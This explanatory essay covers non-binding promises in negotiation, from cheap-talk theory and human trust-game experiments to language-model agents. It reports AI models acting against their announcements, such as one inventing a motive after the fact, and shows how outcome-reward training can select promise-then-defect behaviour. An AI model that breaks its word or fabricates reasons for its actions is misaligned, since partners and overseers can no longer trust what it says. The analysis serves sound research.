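# How negotiating language agents come to make promises and break them

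## What a non-binding promise is, and when keeping it pays

A non-binding promise is a statement about one's own future action that another party may rely on but nobody can enforce. People make such promises all the time, and so do agents built on language models, the programs behind chatbots. These agents now bargain over prices, divide goods and form alliances in games. They produce messages and actions as separate outputs, and nothing in their design forces the two to match. Whether they match depends largely on what the agent's training rewarded. Economists worked out much of the relevant theory before language models existed.

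In the simplest case, two agents choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or to defect, which means to benefit themselves at their partner's expense. They may exchange messages beforehand. One agent writes, "I will cooperate this round, and I hope you will too." The partner agrees and cooperates, but the first agent defects. The defector earns 5 points and its partner earns none, whereas each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

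This game is a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the agent's points and then the partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, each gets only 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

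### Promises, lies, bluffs and changes of plan

A seller's agent makes a promise when it writes to a buyer's agent, "Pay today and I will ship on Friday." If the buyer pays and the seller's agent sends the goods to someone else, it has broken the promise, whatever it intended when it wrote the message. A lie is a statement that the speaker internally represents as false when making it, so the shipping promise was a lie only if the agent already planned not to ship. If the agent meant to ship but a flood closed the road on Thursday, it still broke the promise, but through an honest change of plan.

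A bluff about private facts is not a promise, because it doesn't commit the agent to do anything. For example, a buyer's agent may claim that it cannot pay more than $700 when its reservation price, the most it would pay, is $900. "This is my final offer" is a borderline case, because it also implies that the speaker will reject anything worse.

Studies often count these things together. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, use the word "lie" for every action that differs from an earlier announcement. In one of their games three agents share a lake and each takes up to five fish; if the total passes nine, everyone gets nothing. The researchers assigned the announcements and asked the model only for its catch. Three of their cases show how much the one word covers:

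- Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, had an announcement of 0 fish and took 5. It explained that it had announced 0 "to encourage others to catch more". It had not chosen the announcement, so this motive was made up afterwards.
- Qwen3-30B, from Alibaba, also had an announcement of 0. Its reasoning says that catching more would violate its promise and concludes that 0 is best, but the recorded catch is 5. Either the model failed to act on its own reasoning, or the record paired that reasoning with a different answer, since the researchers drew five answers per case and kept the most common one.
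- In another case Qwen3-30B had an announcement of 2 while the others stood at 8. It took 1, because 2 would have emptied the lake for everyone.

All three agents did something other than what they had announced, but none of them clearly lied. Distinguishing a lie from a change of plan requires a record of what the agent intended before it spoke. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collect such a record in *When Agents Lie* by asking each model for a private plan, then a public announcement, then an action.

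### Why talk can mean nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk when it binds nobody and sending it does not directly change anyone's payoff. Such a message can still change the outcome because the listener may act on it, and it has this influence because the two sides' interests overlap. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in their survey *Cheap Talk*, point out that a misled listener makes a mistake, which also hurts the speaker where their interests overlap.

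*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) presents the founding model, which deals with private facts. A sender knows something, and a receiver then chooses an action that determines how both of them fare. In Farrell and Rabin's version, the sender is a job applicant of ability *t* who would most like the employer to believe that her ability is *t* + *b*. Exact reports fail because if the employer marks every claim down by some amount *c*, the applicant claims *t* + *b* + *c*. She may still report truthfully in coarser terms. If the employer only distinguishes "low", "middling" and "high", even the smallest exaggeration available may put her in a job she cannot do, in which case she prefers the truth. The larger *b* is, the coarser the language has to be. In the extreme case, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both sides what they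 would get if the talk meant nothing, as a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Every cheap talk game has one that economists call babbling. If the listener ignores all messages, the speaker has no reason to make them informative, and if they are uninformative, the listener is right to ignore them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that when learning agents finish training with a useless message channel, they have converged, but to the wrong equilibrium, and a better optimiser will not fix this.

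Agents that had to invent their own signals have behaved much as the theory predicts. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), cheap talk helped agents divide goods when they cared about the joint result, but not when they were self-interested. Self-interested agents learned to negotiate fairly only through a channel of verifiable, binding proposals. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports similar failures in other games that set individual against collective reward. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) shows theoretically that learning by trial and reward never settles on a stable language when the sender's and receiver's preferences are misaligned.

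Farrell and Rabin think babbling is a poor prediction of how people talk, at least where nobody has a reason to lie. People share a language, so they start from a sentence's usual meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Talk can still fail if they don't believe the speaker, even though they understand the words. Language models are more like people in this respect than like the agents of 2018. They have already been trained on English, so a partner understands a promise from the first round and only has to decide whether to believe it.

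### Two tests of a stated intention

Farrell and Rabin use two tests to judge whether a listener should believe "I will do X". A message is *self-committing* if the speaker wants to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. If someone who wants company at dinner tells a friend "I'm off to Eatery 2", her message passes both tests. If he believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too, and she would gain nothing by sending him to the wrong restaurant.

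In the prisoner's dilemma, the message "I will cooperate" is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. It is not self-committing because, if the partner believes it and cooperates, the speaker earns 3 by keeping its word and 5 by breaking it. It is not self-signalling because the speaker wants the partner to believe it whether or not it intends to cooperate. The partner's cooperation raises the speaker's payoff from 0 to 3 if the speaker cooperates and from 1 to 5 if it defects, so a speaker that intends to defect gains more from being believed.

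The stag hunt is a harder case. Two hunters choose between stag and rabbits. In Farrell and Rabin's numbers, each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits; if they split up, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because if the other hunter believes it, the speaker gets 9 by keeping his word and 8 by breaking it. But a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, because he then gets 8 rather than 7, so the message is not self-signalling. Robert Aumann concluded in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that the players learn nothing from such an agreement about what either will do. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the strength of this argument but suspected that talk would help anyway.

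Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this disagreement with students in Barcelona. One player in each pair marked an intended move on a slip of paper, the other read it, and both then chose. Over ten rounds with changing partners, 95% of senders announced stag, and both players chose it in 86% of cases, against 16% in sessions without messages. With the payoffs above, a hunter should choose stag only if the other will do so with probability at least 7/8 (the point where 9*x* equals 8*x* + 7(1 − *x*)). Senders who announced stag chose it 94% of the time, so it made sense to believe them.

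Charness ran a prisoner's dilemma as a control, with the same paper slips. Senders announced cooperation in 71 of 90 cases and followed through in 7 of those 71. So the payoffs mattered, and the written slip was not why people had kept their word in the stag hunt. The self-committing test alone would predict roughly these results in both games.

The timing of the message also mattered. In another stag hunt treatment, the sender had to choose a move before writing the message, and the share of pairs reaching the good outcome dropped to 38%. A message written after the choice describes something already decided, so it can be a lie in the strict sense, whereas one written before the choice can still influence what the sender does. Schlag and Vida (2015) base a theory of credible talk on this difference, with separate models for talk about future plans and talk about past actions. The difference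 is also relevant to language agents, since many of them write out a private plan before they send anything.

### What a promise earns

Back to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose that after hearing a promise the partner cooperates with probability *q*. The agent can then expect:

- from promising and defecting, 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*;
- from promising and keeping the promise, 3*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 3*q*.

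The difference is 1 + *q*, which is positive for every *q*, so breaking the promise always earns more. The difference grows as the partner becomes more trusting.

Let *q*₀ be the chance that the partner cooperates without hearing a promise. An agent that defects without promising anything expects 1 + 4*q*₀, so promising to cooperate and then defecting adds 4(*q* − *q*₀). If promises make the partner at all more likely to cooperate, the agent earns most by making one and breaking it.

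Talk does seem to make language models cooperate more, even when they have had no special training in such games. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran the prisoner's dilemma with these same four payoffs on four small open models. The models cooperated 58.6% of the time without messages and 82.1% of the time when each player could send one short sentence per round. If those figures were *q*₀ and *q*, defecting in silence would earn 3.34 points, promising and defecting 4.28, and promising and keeping 2.46. The figures are only a rough stand-in, because the models played ten rounds with the same partner and were told not to disclose the move they planned, so few of the messages can have been explicit promises.

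### How training finds the broken promise

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has seen to what it says and does; here, that rule is the trained model. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays the game many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the words and moves of high-scoring attempts become more likely. With an *outcome reward*, the score depends only on the final payoff. A promise and the defection that breaks it belong to the same attempt, so the algorithm makes them more or less likely together, without any representation of deceit.

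Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces now and then. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes how, in small negotiating models, imitating examples widens the range of behaviour and reinforcement learning selects the behaviours that earn more reward. Phrases such as "firm" and "final offer" appeared in 2% of one model's messages in a job-interview game before training and in 43% afterwards. Promises don't require this imitation step, because human text is full of them.

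GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is a common method of this kind. It samples a group of attempts from the same starting point and scores each against the group's average. Take a partner that cooperates after a promise and defects after silence, and a group containing one attempt of each type:

| Attempt | Points | Against the average of 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise, then defect | 5 | +2.75 |
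| Promise, then cooperate | 3 | +0.75 |
| Silence, then defect | 1 | −1.25 |
| Silence, then cooperate | 0 | −2.25 |

At this stage the update also makes kept promises more likely, because they score higher than silence. But once broken promises are common, a typical group might score 5, 5, 5 and 3, where the 3 is the kept promise. That is 1.5 below the average of 4.5, so training now makes kept promises less likely. A researcher who stopped the run early could therefore see promise-keeping increase, even though further training would have eliminated it.

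The partner in this example is a *fixed opponent*, one whose policy does not change while the agent trains against it. It keeps trusting the agent no matter how often the agent cheats it, so *q* stays high and breaking a promise remains just as valuable.

In *self-play* the agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, and the partner learns too. Suppose the agent keeps its promises with probability *k*. A partner that cooperates earns 3*k*, and one that defects earns 1 + 4*k*, which is more at every *k*. A partner trained on its own single-round payoff thus learns to defect after a promise even when most promises are sincere. As it does so, *q* falls towards 0 and the agent's 1 + 4*q* falls towards 1. Promises then no longer raise *q* or the agent's reward, but training doesn't discourage them either, because when every attempt in a GRPO group earns 1 point, each equals the average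 and the update is zero. The agents may go on promising cooperation in fluent English while both defect, which is babbling again, although a transcript could easily pass for negotiation.

### What makes keeping pay

Repetition can reverse the result. Suppose the two agents meet round after round, and the partner cooperates until the agent breaks its word, after which both defect for good. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy. Let the discount factor *δ* be the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now; it can also stand for the chance that another round follows. Keeping the promise in every round is worth 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + …, or 3/(1 − *δ*). Breaking it at once brings 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping is at least as good if

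3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ* = 5 − 4*δ*, that is, if *δ* ≥ 1/2.

Later rounds give an agent a reason to keep its promises only if those rounds count in training. An agent effectively has a discount factor of zero if its score covers only the current round or its partner forgets everything between rounds, no matter how many rounds it plays.

Partners also miss things. Let *p* be the probability that the partner notices a broken promise, and suppose that cooperation simply continues when it does not. Breaking the promise once then brings 5 now, followed by a stream of 1s with probability *p* or a stream of 3s with probability 1 − *p*. On average each later round is worth 3 − 2*p*. Keeping is at least as good if

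3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*(3 − 2*p*) = 5 − 2*δ*(1 + *p*), that is, if *δ* ≥ 1/(1 + *p*).

If the partner notices every breach, the threshold is again 1/2. The threshold rises to 2/3 if the partner notices half of all breaches, and to about 0.91 if it notices one in ten. If it notices none, even a very patient agent gains by cheating.

Meeting the threshold makes a promise self-committing, but not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin make this point about two firms, one of which invites the other to restrict output. With the payoffs used here, an agent that proposes lasting cooperation and cheats in the first round earns 5, then 1 in every later round, while an agent that proposes nothing earns 1 in every round. The false proposal gains the cheat 4 points, so a patient partner still cannot take a proposal as proof of good intentions. Farrell and Rabin add that the proposal would become self-signalling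 if the punishment left the cheat sufficiently worse off than if it had never cooperated. Mutual defection cannot do that, because it only returns the cheat to 1 point per round. The partner would also need a way to sanction the cheat, which means acting against an agent because it broke an agreement, even if doing so lowers one's own payoff.

A direct penalty on broken promises works even without future rounds. With a penalty of *f* points, breaking a promise earns 1 + 4*q* − *f* and keeping it earns 3*q*, so keeping is at least as good when *f* ≥ 1 + *q*. Since *q* cannot exceed 1, a penalty of 2 suffices against any partner. If the penalty lands only with probability *p*, it has to be 2/*p* to guarantee this. A developer could build the penalty into the training score, or a contract could impose it. Many people seem to face a similar penalty in the guilt they feel at disappointing someone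 who relied on them.

The penalty falls only on agents that have promised something, so an agent can avoid it by staying silent. An agent that says nothing and defects still expects 1 + 4*q*₀, while a kept promise can never earn more than 3. The agent therefore does best to stay silent and defect if its partner cooperates more than half the time without hearing a promise. The models that Lorè and colleagues tested cooperated 58.6% of the time without messages, which would be above that threshold. Penalising only one side also doesn't change the other side's incentive to defect, since a partner that knows the agent will cooperate still earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Cooperation is a best response for each agent only if both make promises and both face the penalty.

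## Why people keep promises in laboratory games

Most people who make a promise in a laboratory game keep it, even to a stranger they will never meet, when breaking it would earn them more and nobody could punish them. Students in Charness's control game with the paper slips were an exception. They did roughly what a player who cares only about points should do in a prisoner's dilemma, which is to promise to cooperate and then defect. Economists have proposed two main reasons why people keep promises. People may feel guilty about disappointing someone who expected better of them, or they may dislike breaking their word whatever anyone expects. In both accounts, people keep promises to avoid a bad feeling that is not counted in the money payoffs or in an outcome reward.

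### A trust game with a hidden choice

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, designed the game that most of this research uses. Two strangers, A and B, can start a joint project. If A chooses Out, there is no project and each gets $5. If A chooses In, B decides whether to roll a die. If B doesn't roll, B gets $14 and A gets nothing. If B rolls, B gets $10 whatever the result, and A gets $12 unless the die shows a 1, in which case A gets nothing. A roll gives A $10 on average.

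A selfish B never rolls, because B gets $14 for not rolling and only $10 for rolling. If A foresees this, A stays out and each gets $5, when each could have expected $10. The die is there to hide B's choice. If A gets nothing, A cannot tell whether B refused to roll or rolled a 1. Economists call this hidden action. In real partnerships too, one side often cannot see how hard the other has worked.

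Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, played the game once, in anonymous pairs. In some sessions, B could first write A a message with any content. In others, A wrote to B, or neither player wrote. In another version, Out paid each player $7, which made trusting B less attractive. B chose without knowing whether A had come in, so every B made a decision.

| Payoff from Out | Who could write | A chose In | B chose to roll | Both |
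|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Nobody | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 | B | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $5 | A | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| $7 | Nobody | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | B | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Bs rolled more often when they could send messages, by 22 percentage points in one version and 24 in the other. Messages from A did not significantly change what Bs did. The effect therefore seems to depend on what B had said, since contact between the players was not enough to produce it.

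Charness and Dufwenberg then sorted B's messages into promises, which included any statement of intent, and "empty talk". Across the two versions, 48 Bs promised to roll and 38 of them (79%) did, compared with 14 of the 43 (33%) who made no promise. A players were also more likely to choose In after receiving a promise (79%) than otherwise (37%). About one promise in five was broken, including one that read "Choose In and I will Roll You have my word."

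Part of the gap between 79% and 33% may exist because people who already meant to roll had good reason to promise they would. Comparing sessions with and without messages largely avoids this problem, and cooperation was also higher in the sessions where B could write.

### Guilt as a cost

Several standard theories of unselfish behaviour cannot explain this result. If B rolls because B dislikes unequal splits, a message should make no difference, since B knows the split either way. If B rolls to return a kindness, a promise should make B less likely to roll. If A believes the promise, A expects to gain by coming in, so coming in is less of a kindness and B has less reason to return it.

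Charness and Dufwenberg propose *guilt aversion* instead: people suffer when they give others less than those others expected. Let *e* be B's estimate of how likely A thinks a roll is. Such an A expects to receive 10*e* dollars. If B refuses to roll, A receives nothing, so B believes the refusal leaves A 10*e* dollars short. Let *g* be B's sensitivity to guilt, or how many dollars B would pay to avoid causing one dollar of disappointment. Refusing to roll is then worth

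14 − 10*ge*

to B, and rolling is worth 10. B rolls if 14 − 10*ge* < 10, that is, if *ge* > 0.4.

If B promises "I will roll" and thinks A believes it, *e* goes up, and B would feel guiltier about refusing. In the $5 version, Bs' average estimate was 0.46 without messages and 0.64 when they could write. For a B with *g* = 0.7, refusing is worth 14 − 3.2 = 10.8 at the lower estimate, so B refuses. At the higher estimate, refusing is worth 14 − 4.5 = 9.5, so B rolls. An A who understands this has a reason to believe the promise. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, guilt makes the promise self-committing, because B wants to carry it out once A believes it.

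Guilt of this kind resembles the penalty *f* on broken promises in the earlier calculation, except that it grows with the partner's trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain from breaking a promise was 1 + *q*, which also grows with the partner's trust. A guilt-averse player therefore does not necessarily do best by cheating the most trusting partner.

To test the theory, the researchers asked players about their beliefs after everyone had chosen. As guessed what share of Bs had rolled, and Bs guessed the average guess of the As who had come in. A guess within five percentage points of the correct answer earned $5. In all five treatments, Bs who rolled thought that As expected more of them. In the $5 version with messages from B, the average guess was 73% among Bs who rolled and 45% among Bs who refused.

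This correlation fits guilt aversion, but the causation could also run the other way. A B who has decided to roll may assume that others expect it, and Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge that their design cannot rule this out. Bs who promised also guessed 63% on average, compared with 55% for the others, which is a small difference to account for a 46-point gap in rolling.

The alternative explanation is that people dislike breaking their word, and dislike it equally whatever anyone expects. Charness and Dufwenberg argued against this in 2006 because such a dislike cannot explain why many Bs rolled when nobody could send messages, and it seems to predict remorse in poker, where players deceive one another freely because nobody expects the truth. A dislike of lying therefore isn't the whole explanation, but it may still play a part when someone has made a promise.

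### Separating the promise from the expectation

When someone makes a promise, they give their word and normally also raise the listener's expectations. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated these two effects by switching participants' partners after the conversation.

The experiment involved 192 students in Jena, Germany. In each round, two of them exchanged short messages, and then a random draw made one of them the "dictator". The dictator faced the same choice as B in the trust game, with payoffs in euros. The dictator could keep €14 and leave the other student with nothing, or roll, which paid the dictator €10 and gave the other a 5/6 chance of €12. In the messages, before either student knew who would decide, most promised to roll if chosen.

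In half of the pairs, the computer now gave the dictator a new recipient from another pair. These dictators knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier conversation, which nearly all of them did. Recipients never learned whether they had been switched, so those who had received a promise went on expecting a roll, whether or not their current dictator had made the promise.

The table shows how often dictators rolled. The numbers in brackets are the dictators' average estimates of how strongly the recipient expected a roll, on a scale from 0 to 1.

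| | Original partner | New partner, promised a roll by someone else | New partner, promised nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dictator had promised to roll** | 73% (0.80) | 54% (0.76) | 52% (0.62) |
| **Dictator had not promised** | 52% (0.60) | 54% (0.70) | 56% (0.58) |

Dictators who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time for the person they had made the promise to, and 54% of the time for a stranger who had received the same promise from someone else. Their estimates of what the recipient expected did not differ significantly between the two cases. Because the computer switched pairs at random, differences between people who make promises and people who don't do not explain the gap.

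Among dictators with a new partner, those whose partner had received a promise from someone else thought the partner expected more of them (0.76 against 0.62, among dictators who had also made a promise), but they rolled no more often than the others. A dictator's own promise also had no visible effect when it had been made to someone else.

Vanberg concludes that people value keeping their word for its own sake, and that a promise creates an obligation to the person who received it. Guilt may still be involved, but on this view it comes from failing to do what one should, whereas in Charness and Dufwenberg's theory it comes from giving someone less than they expected.

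This argument has a gap, because a switched dictator disappoints hopes that another person raised, and people may feel responsible only for hopes they raised themselves. If so, the experiment shows that an expectation alone is not enough to make people roll, but it doesn't show that expectations stop mattering once someone has made a promise.

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, tested that possibility by keeping the promise and the partner fixed and changing only the expectation. They ran their game with 280 students in Los Angeles:

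1. The dictator writes the recipient a message, and the recipient either stays in or leaves, in which case each gets $2.
2. A random draw selects a "reliable" or an "unreliable" device. With the reliable one, the dictator has a 5/6 chance of being able to give anything at all. With the unreliable one, the chance is 1/6.
3. Both players know which device is in use, but only the dictator knows whether giving has turned out to be possible.
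4. A dictator who is able to give chooses an amount between nothing and $12, and giving the full $12 costs her $4.

A recipient who fully believes a promise of $12 expects $10 on average under the reliable device and $2 under the unreliable one. If the dictator can give, she faces the same choice and has made the same promise under both devices, but she knows that the recipient expects more under the reliable one.

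Dictators who had made a promise gave $7.08 on average under the reliable device and $6.48 under the unreliable one, a statistically significant difference. The difference was not significant among dictators who had sent only empty talk or no message. Ederer and Stremitzer call this pattern *conditional guilt aversion*, meaning that people respond to another person's expectations only when their own promise supports those expectations. This would also explain why Vanberg's switched dictators ignored what their new partners had been led to expect.

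The effect is real but small. Sixty cents is little compared with the change in what a trusting recipient could expect, and in the model that Ederer and Stremitzer fitted to the data, slightly less than half of the participants showed no guilt aversion. Each dictator also decided for both devices side by side, which may have encouraged some to give two different answers. Participants chose whether to promise, so those who did may already have differed from those who didn't. *Promises, expectations & causation* raises a broader objection.

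That 2019 paper points out that neither experiment varied both the promise and the expectation, so the two effects are hard to compare.

In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg moved to a mixed view, writing that guilt aversion describes one important part of human motivation and a dislike of lying describes another. The distinction matters to developers who want to penalize broken promises in an agent's training. They can calculate a fixed penalty by comparing the agent's words with its actions, but a penalty based on guilt also requires an estimate of what the partner expected.

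### Which words bind

*Broken Promises* mainly tests whether the bare words of a promise are enough. Charness and Dufwenberg ran the $5 trust game again with 96 new participants. This time B could not write freely, and instead chose whether to pass A a sheet that read "I promise to choose Roll" or a blank one.

These ready-made promises had little effect. Both players cooperated in 29% of pairs, compared with 50% when B could write freely. Of the As who received a ready-made promise, 56% came in, the same rate as in the sessions without messages. Of those who received a promise in B's own words, 92% came in. Bs kept 61% of the ready-made promises and 75% of the free-form ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

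So the ready-made promise failed mainly because it did not persuade the listener, A. One likely reason is that it was too easy to send. Of the 48 Bs, 41 (85%) chose the promise over the blank sheet, whereas only 57% of Bs had made a promise when they had to write their own. When nearly everyone sends the same sentence, A learns little from receiving it. Unlike the original instructions, the written instructions also said that the promise was not binding, which may have made As more cautious.

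When a language model makes a promise, personal wording may be a less reliable sign that the model will keep it. A person has to think of making a promise and find words for it, and this effort may help convince the listener. A model can put a warm, specific promise in every message with almost no effort.

Small differences in wording also affect whether the speaker feels bound. Schütte and Thoma (2014), in *Promises and Image Concerns*, ran a similar trust game in Munich in which B picked one of three ready-made messages: "I promise to choose Roll", "I will choose Roll", or a greeting. The B players kept most of their promises but tended to break their statements of intent. The A players, who did not know which other messages B could have sent, trusted both equally. B players who planned to cheat may have preferred "I will" because it felt less like a lie.

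Both sentences are promises by the definition used here, but results from one kind of wording may not carry over to another. The slips in Charness's prisoner's dilemma recorded only an intended move, which may be one reason so few senders felt bound by them.

Contestants on television seem to make similar distinctions when much more money is at stake. In the final of the British game show *Golden Balls*, two contestants talk and then secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each takes half. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) classified contestants' statements by whether they were explicit and whether they were unconditional. The idea was that people who dislike lying, but plan to steal, choose words that they can later interpret as true. Contestants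 who made implicit or conditional statements were less likely to split.

### Whether being watched explains it

People might also keep promises because they don't want others to see them as promise-breakers. Hidden action removes only some of this pressure, because the experimenter can still see who cheated.

Schütte and Thoma tested whether people keep promises more often when their partner will find out what they did. After player B had sent the message, the computer told B whether player A would learn B's choice at the end. The A players did not know that there were two conditions, so their expectations could not differ between them. The B players kept 85% of their promises when A would find out and 81% when A would not, a difference that was not significant. Because so many people kept their promises in private, exposure had little room to raise the rate.

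*An examination of the effect of messages on cooperation* (Deck, Servátka and Tucker, 2013) tested whether people keep promises because they want to look good to the experimenter. It compared the usual single-blind payment procedure with a double-blind one, in which the experimenter cannot link a choice to the person who made it. If people kept promises for this reason, messages should have raised cooperation only in the single-blind sessions.

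The messages did not detectably raise overall cooperation under either procedure, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people keep promises because they are being watched. It is, however, evidence that the effect of messages is less dependable than the Santa Barbara results suggest. An earlier working paper, *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"*, instead reported double-blind results that were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones and presented them as strong evidence for internal motives.

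### A language model as the partner

None of the laboratory games since Charness's slips gave a selfish player a reason to keep a promise, but a repeated game can. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) used repeated prisoner's dilemmas to test whether people respond to a language model's words as they do to a person's. Most of the 234 participants played against GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, and knew that their partner was a chatbot.

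In each round, mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points and mutual defection 17. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 37 and left the other with 0. After every round there was an 80% chance of another. With these payoffs, the earlier calculation for a partner who never forgives a breach gives a threshold continuation probability of (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.35. The actual probability was 0.8, so even a selfish player could gain by keeping a promise to cooperate. But defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, so players need some way to settle on the better one.

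Each person played seven such matches. Each match against the model used a new instance with no memory of earlier matches. The researchers varied when the players could chat and, in one treatment, replaced the model with another participant.

| Partner | When they could chat | Participants | Rounds in which the participant cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Never | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round of each match | 72 | 84% |
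| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

Cooperation was much higher after people talked to the model, and one conversation per match was enough. People cooperated with the model at least as often as with each other. The rate was eight points higher with the model, but this difference was of borderline statistical significance and shrank to three points in the last three matches.

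Chat seems to have changed people's behavior more than the model's. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in about 90% of matches or more, with or without chat. Without chat, cooperation still broke down in 64% of matches, and the human defected first in nearly all of those. With chat before the first round, it broke down in 27%.

The timing of talk has mattered more between people than with the model. Anwar and Georgalos took their payoffs from an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which people played only other people. Cooperation in that experiment rose from 26% without talk to 79% with one conversation per match, and to 90% with a conversation before every round. Players saw each other's moves through a signal that was wrong a tenth of the time, so the cooperation levels in the two experiments are not directly comparable. But the extra conversations added about 11 percentage points between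 people and less than one point with the model. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use later conversations to repair cooperation after someone defects, and that there is little need for this with a partner who rarely defects first.

Two features of the design limit these comparisons. People played with the model with chat in Lancaster and without chat in Birmingham, where the sessions between two people also took place. Anwar and Georgalos expect no difference between the two student populations, but the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of chat from that of location. It also had no treatment in which two people played without talking, so it cannot show whether talk helps more with a person or with a model.

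The results are somewhat surprising if guilt makes people keep promises. Karpus and colleagues, whom Anwar and Georgalos cite, had found that people expect a machine to cooperate as much as a person would but feel less guilty about exploiting it, so one might expect talk with a machine to achieve less. The repeated game cannot settle this, because people had a selfish reason to keep cooperating with a partner who could retaliate. A single round of the trust game with a language model in A's place would be a cleaner test.

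Anwar and Georgalos also report that people and GPT-5.2 together kept 94–98% of their stated promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. GPT-5.2 made almost all of these statements. When chat was available before every round, it threatened to punish defection in 64% of its turns, while people did so in under 2% of theirs. The difference between promises and threats therefore mostly reflects the behavior of GPT-5.2, which nearly always cooperated when it had said it would and its partner had cooperated, but often did not punish a defection after threatening to.

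The clearest figures on human promises come from the pairs of human players, who cooperated 85% of the time right after promising to and about 78% of the time after messages that contained no promise. The difference is not statistically significant. Most people cooperated whether or not they had promised, probably because future rounds already gave them a reason to. In Vanberg's game, by contrast, a promise was the dictator's only reason to give up an extra €4, and it raised the roll rate by about 20 percentage points.

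## DeepMind's Diplomacy agents and the punishment of broken agreements

A program built only to win a game keeps its promises only if its designers force it to or if doing so helps it win. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, compared these two situations in Diplomacy, a board game in which players make agreements that they are free to break. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) describes first agents that cannot break their agreements, then agents that can, and finally agents that punish those who do. The agents exchange formal contracts about their next moves instead of using natural language, so a program can detect exactly when one of them breaks an agreement.

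### Seven players who need each other

Each player runs one of seven European powers in the years before the First World War. The board is a map of provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. A player may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre they control, and the first to control 18 centres wins. Twelve centres belong to nobody at the start. Once players have taken those, they can gain more only by taking them from one another.

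All units are equally strong and a province holds only one, so when two units try to enter the same province, neither gets in. A player can break the tie by ordering another unit to support the move. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. France and Germany both order an army into Burgundy, and neither gets in. If a second French unit, in Marseilles, supports the move, France has two units against one and takes the province. But if Italy attacks Marseilles, the unit there can no longer give support, and both armies are kept out again. A promise from Italy not to attack Marseilles could therefore be worth a province to France.

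Players talk before each turn, in private if they like. Each then secretly writes orders for all their units, and everyone reveals them at once. According to Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the official rulebook, discussions and written agreements "do not bind a player to anything he or she may say". In one of the rulebook's examples, the Russian player promises the German player that the Russian army will leave Prussia, but orders it to hold. So the German army in Berlin cannot enter Prussia, and the German fleet that was meant to follow it into Berlin cannot move either.

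Such talk would be worthless in a two-player game where one's gain is the other's loss, but with seven players, any two can gain together at the expense of the other five. Calhamer (1975), who designed the game, argues in *Introduction to Diplomacy* that a player is better off with alliances than without them, because there is some chance that the others will keep them. The game uses no dice and all orders become public, so a player who breaks an agreement cannot blame bad luck the way player B could in the trust game with the hidden die roll.

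### How the agents choose a deal

DeepMind already had agents that played Diplomacy without talking. Anthony and colleagues had trained two neural networks for them. A policy network suggests plausible moves in a given position, and a value network estimates each player's chance of winning from it. Both networks first learned from records of games between people and then improved through reinforcement learning. A player can have more than 10²¹ legal combinations of orders in a single turn, so the agents cannot examine them all. They choose a move by sampling:

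1. The policy network suggests a set of candidate moves for the agent's own units.
2. It also supplies a sample of moves that the other six players might make.
3. A program works out the position that would follow from each combination, and the value network estimates the agent's chance of winning from there.
4. The agent plays the candidate with the highest average.

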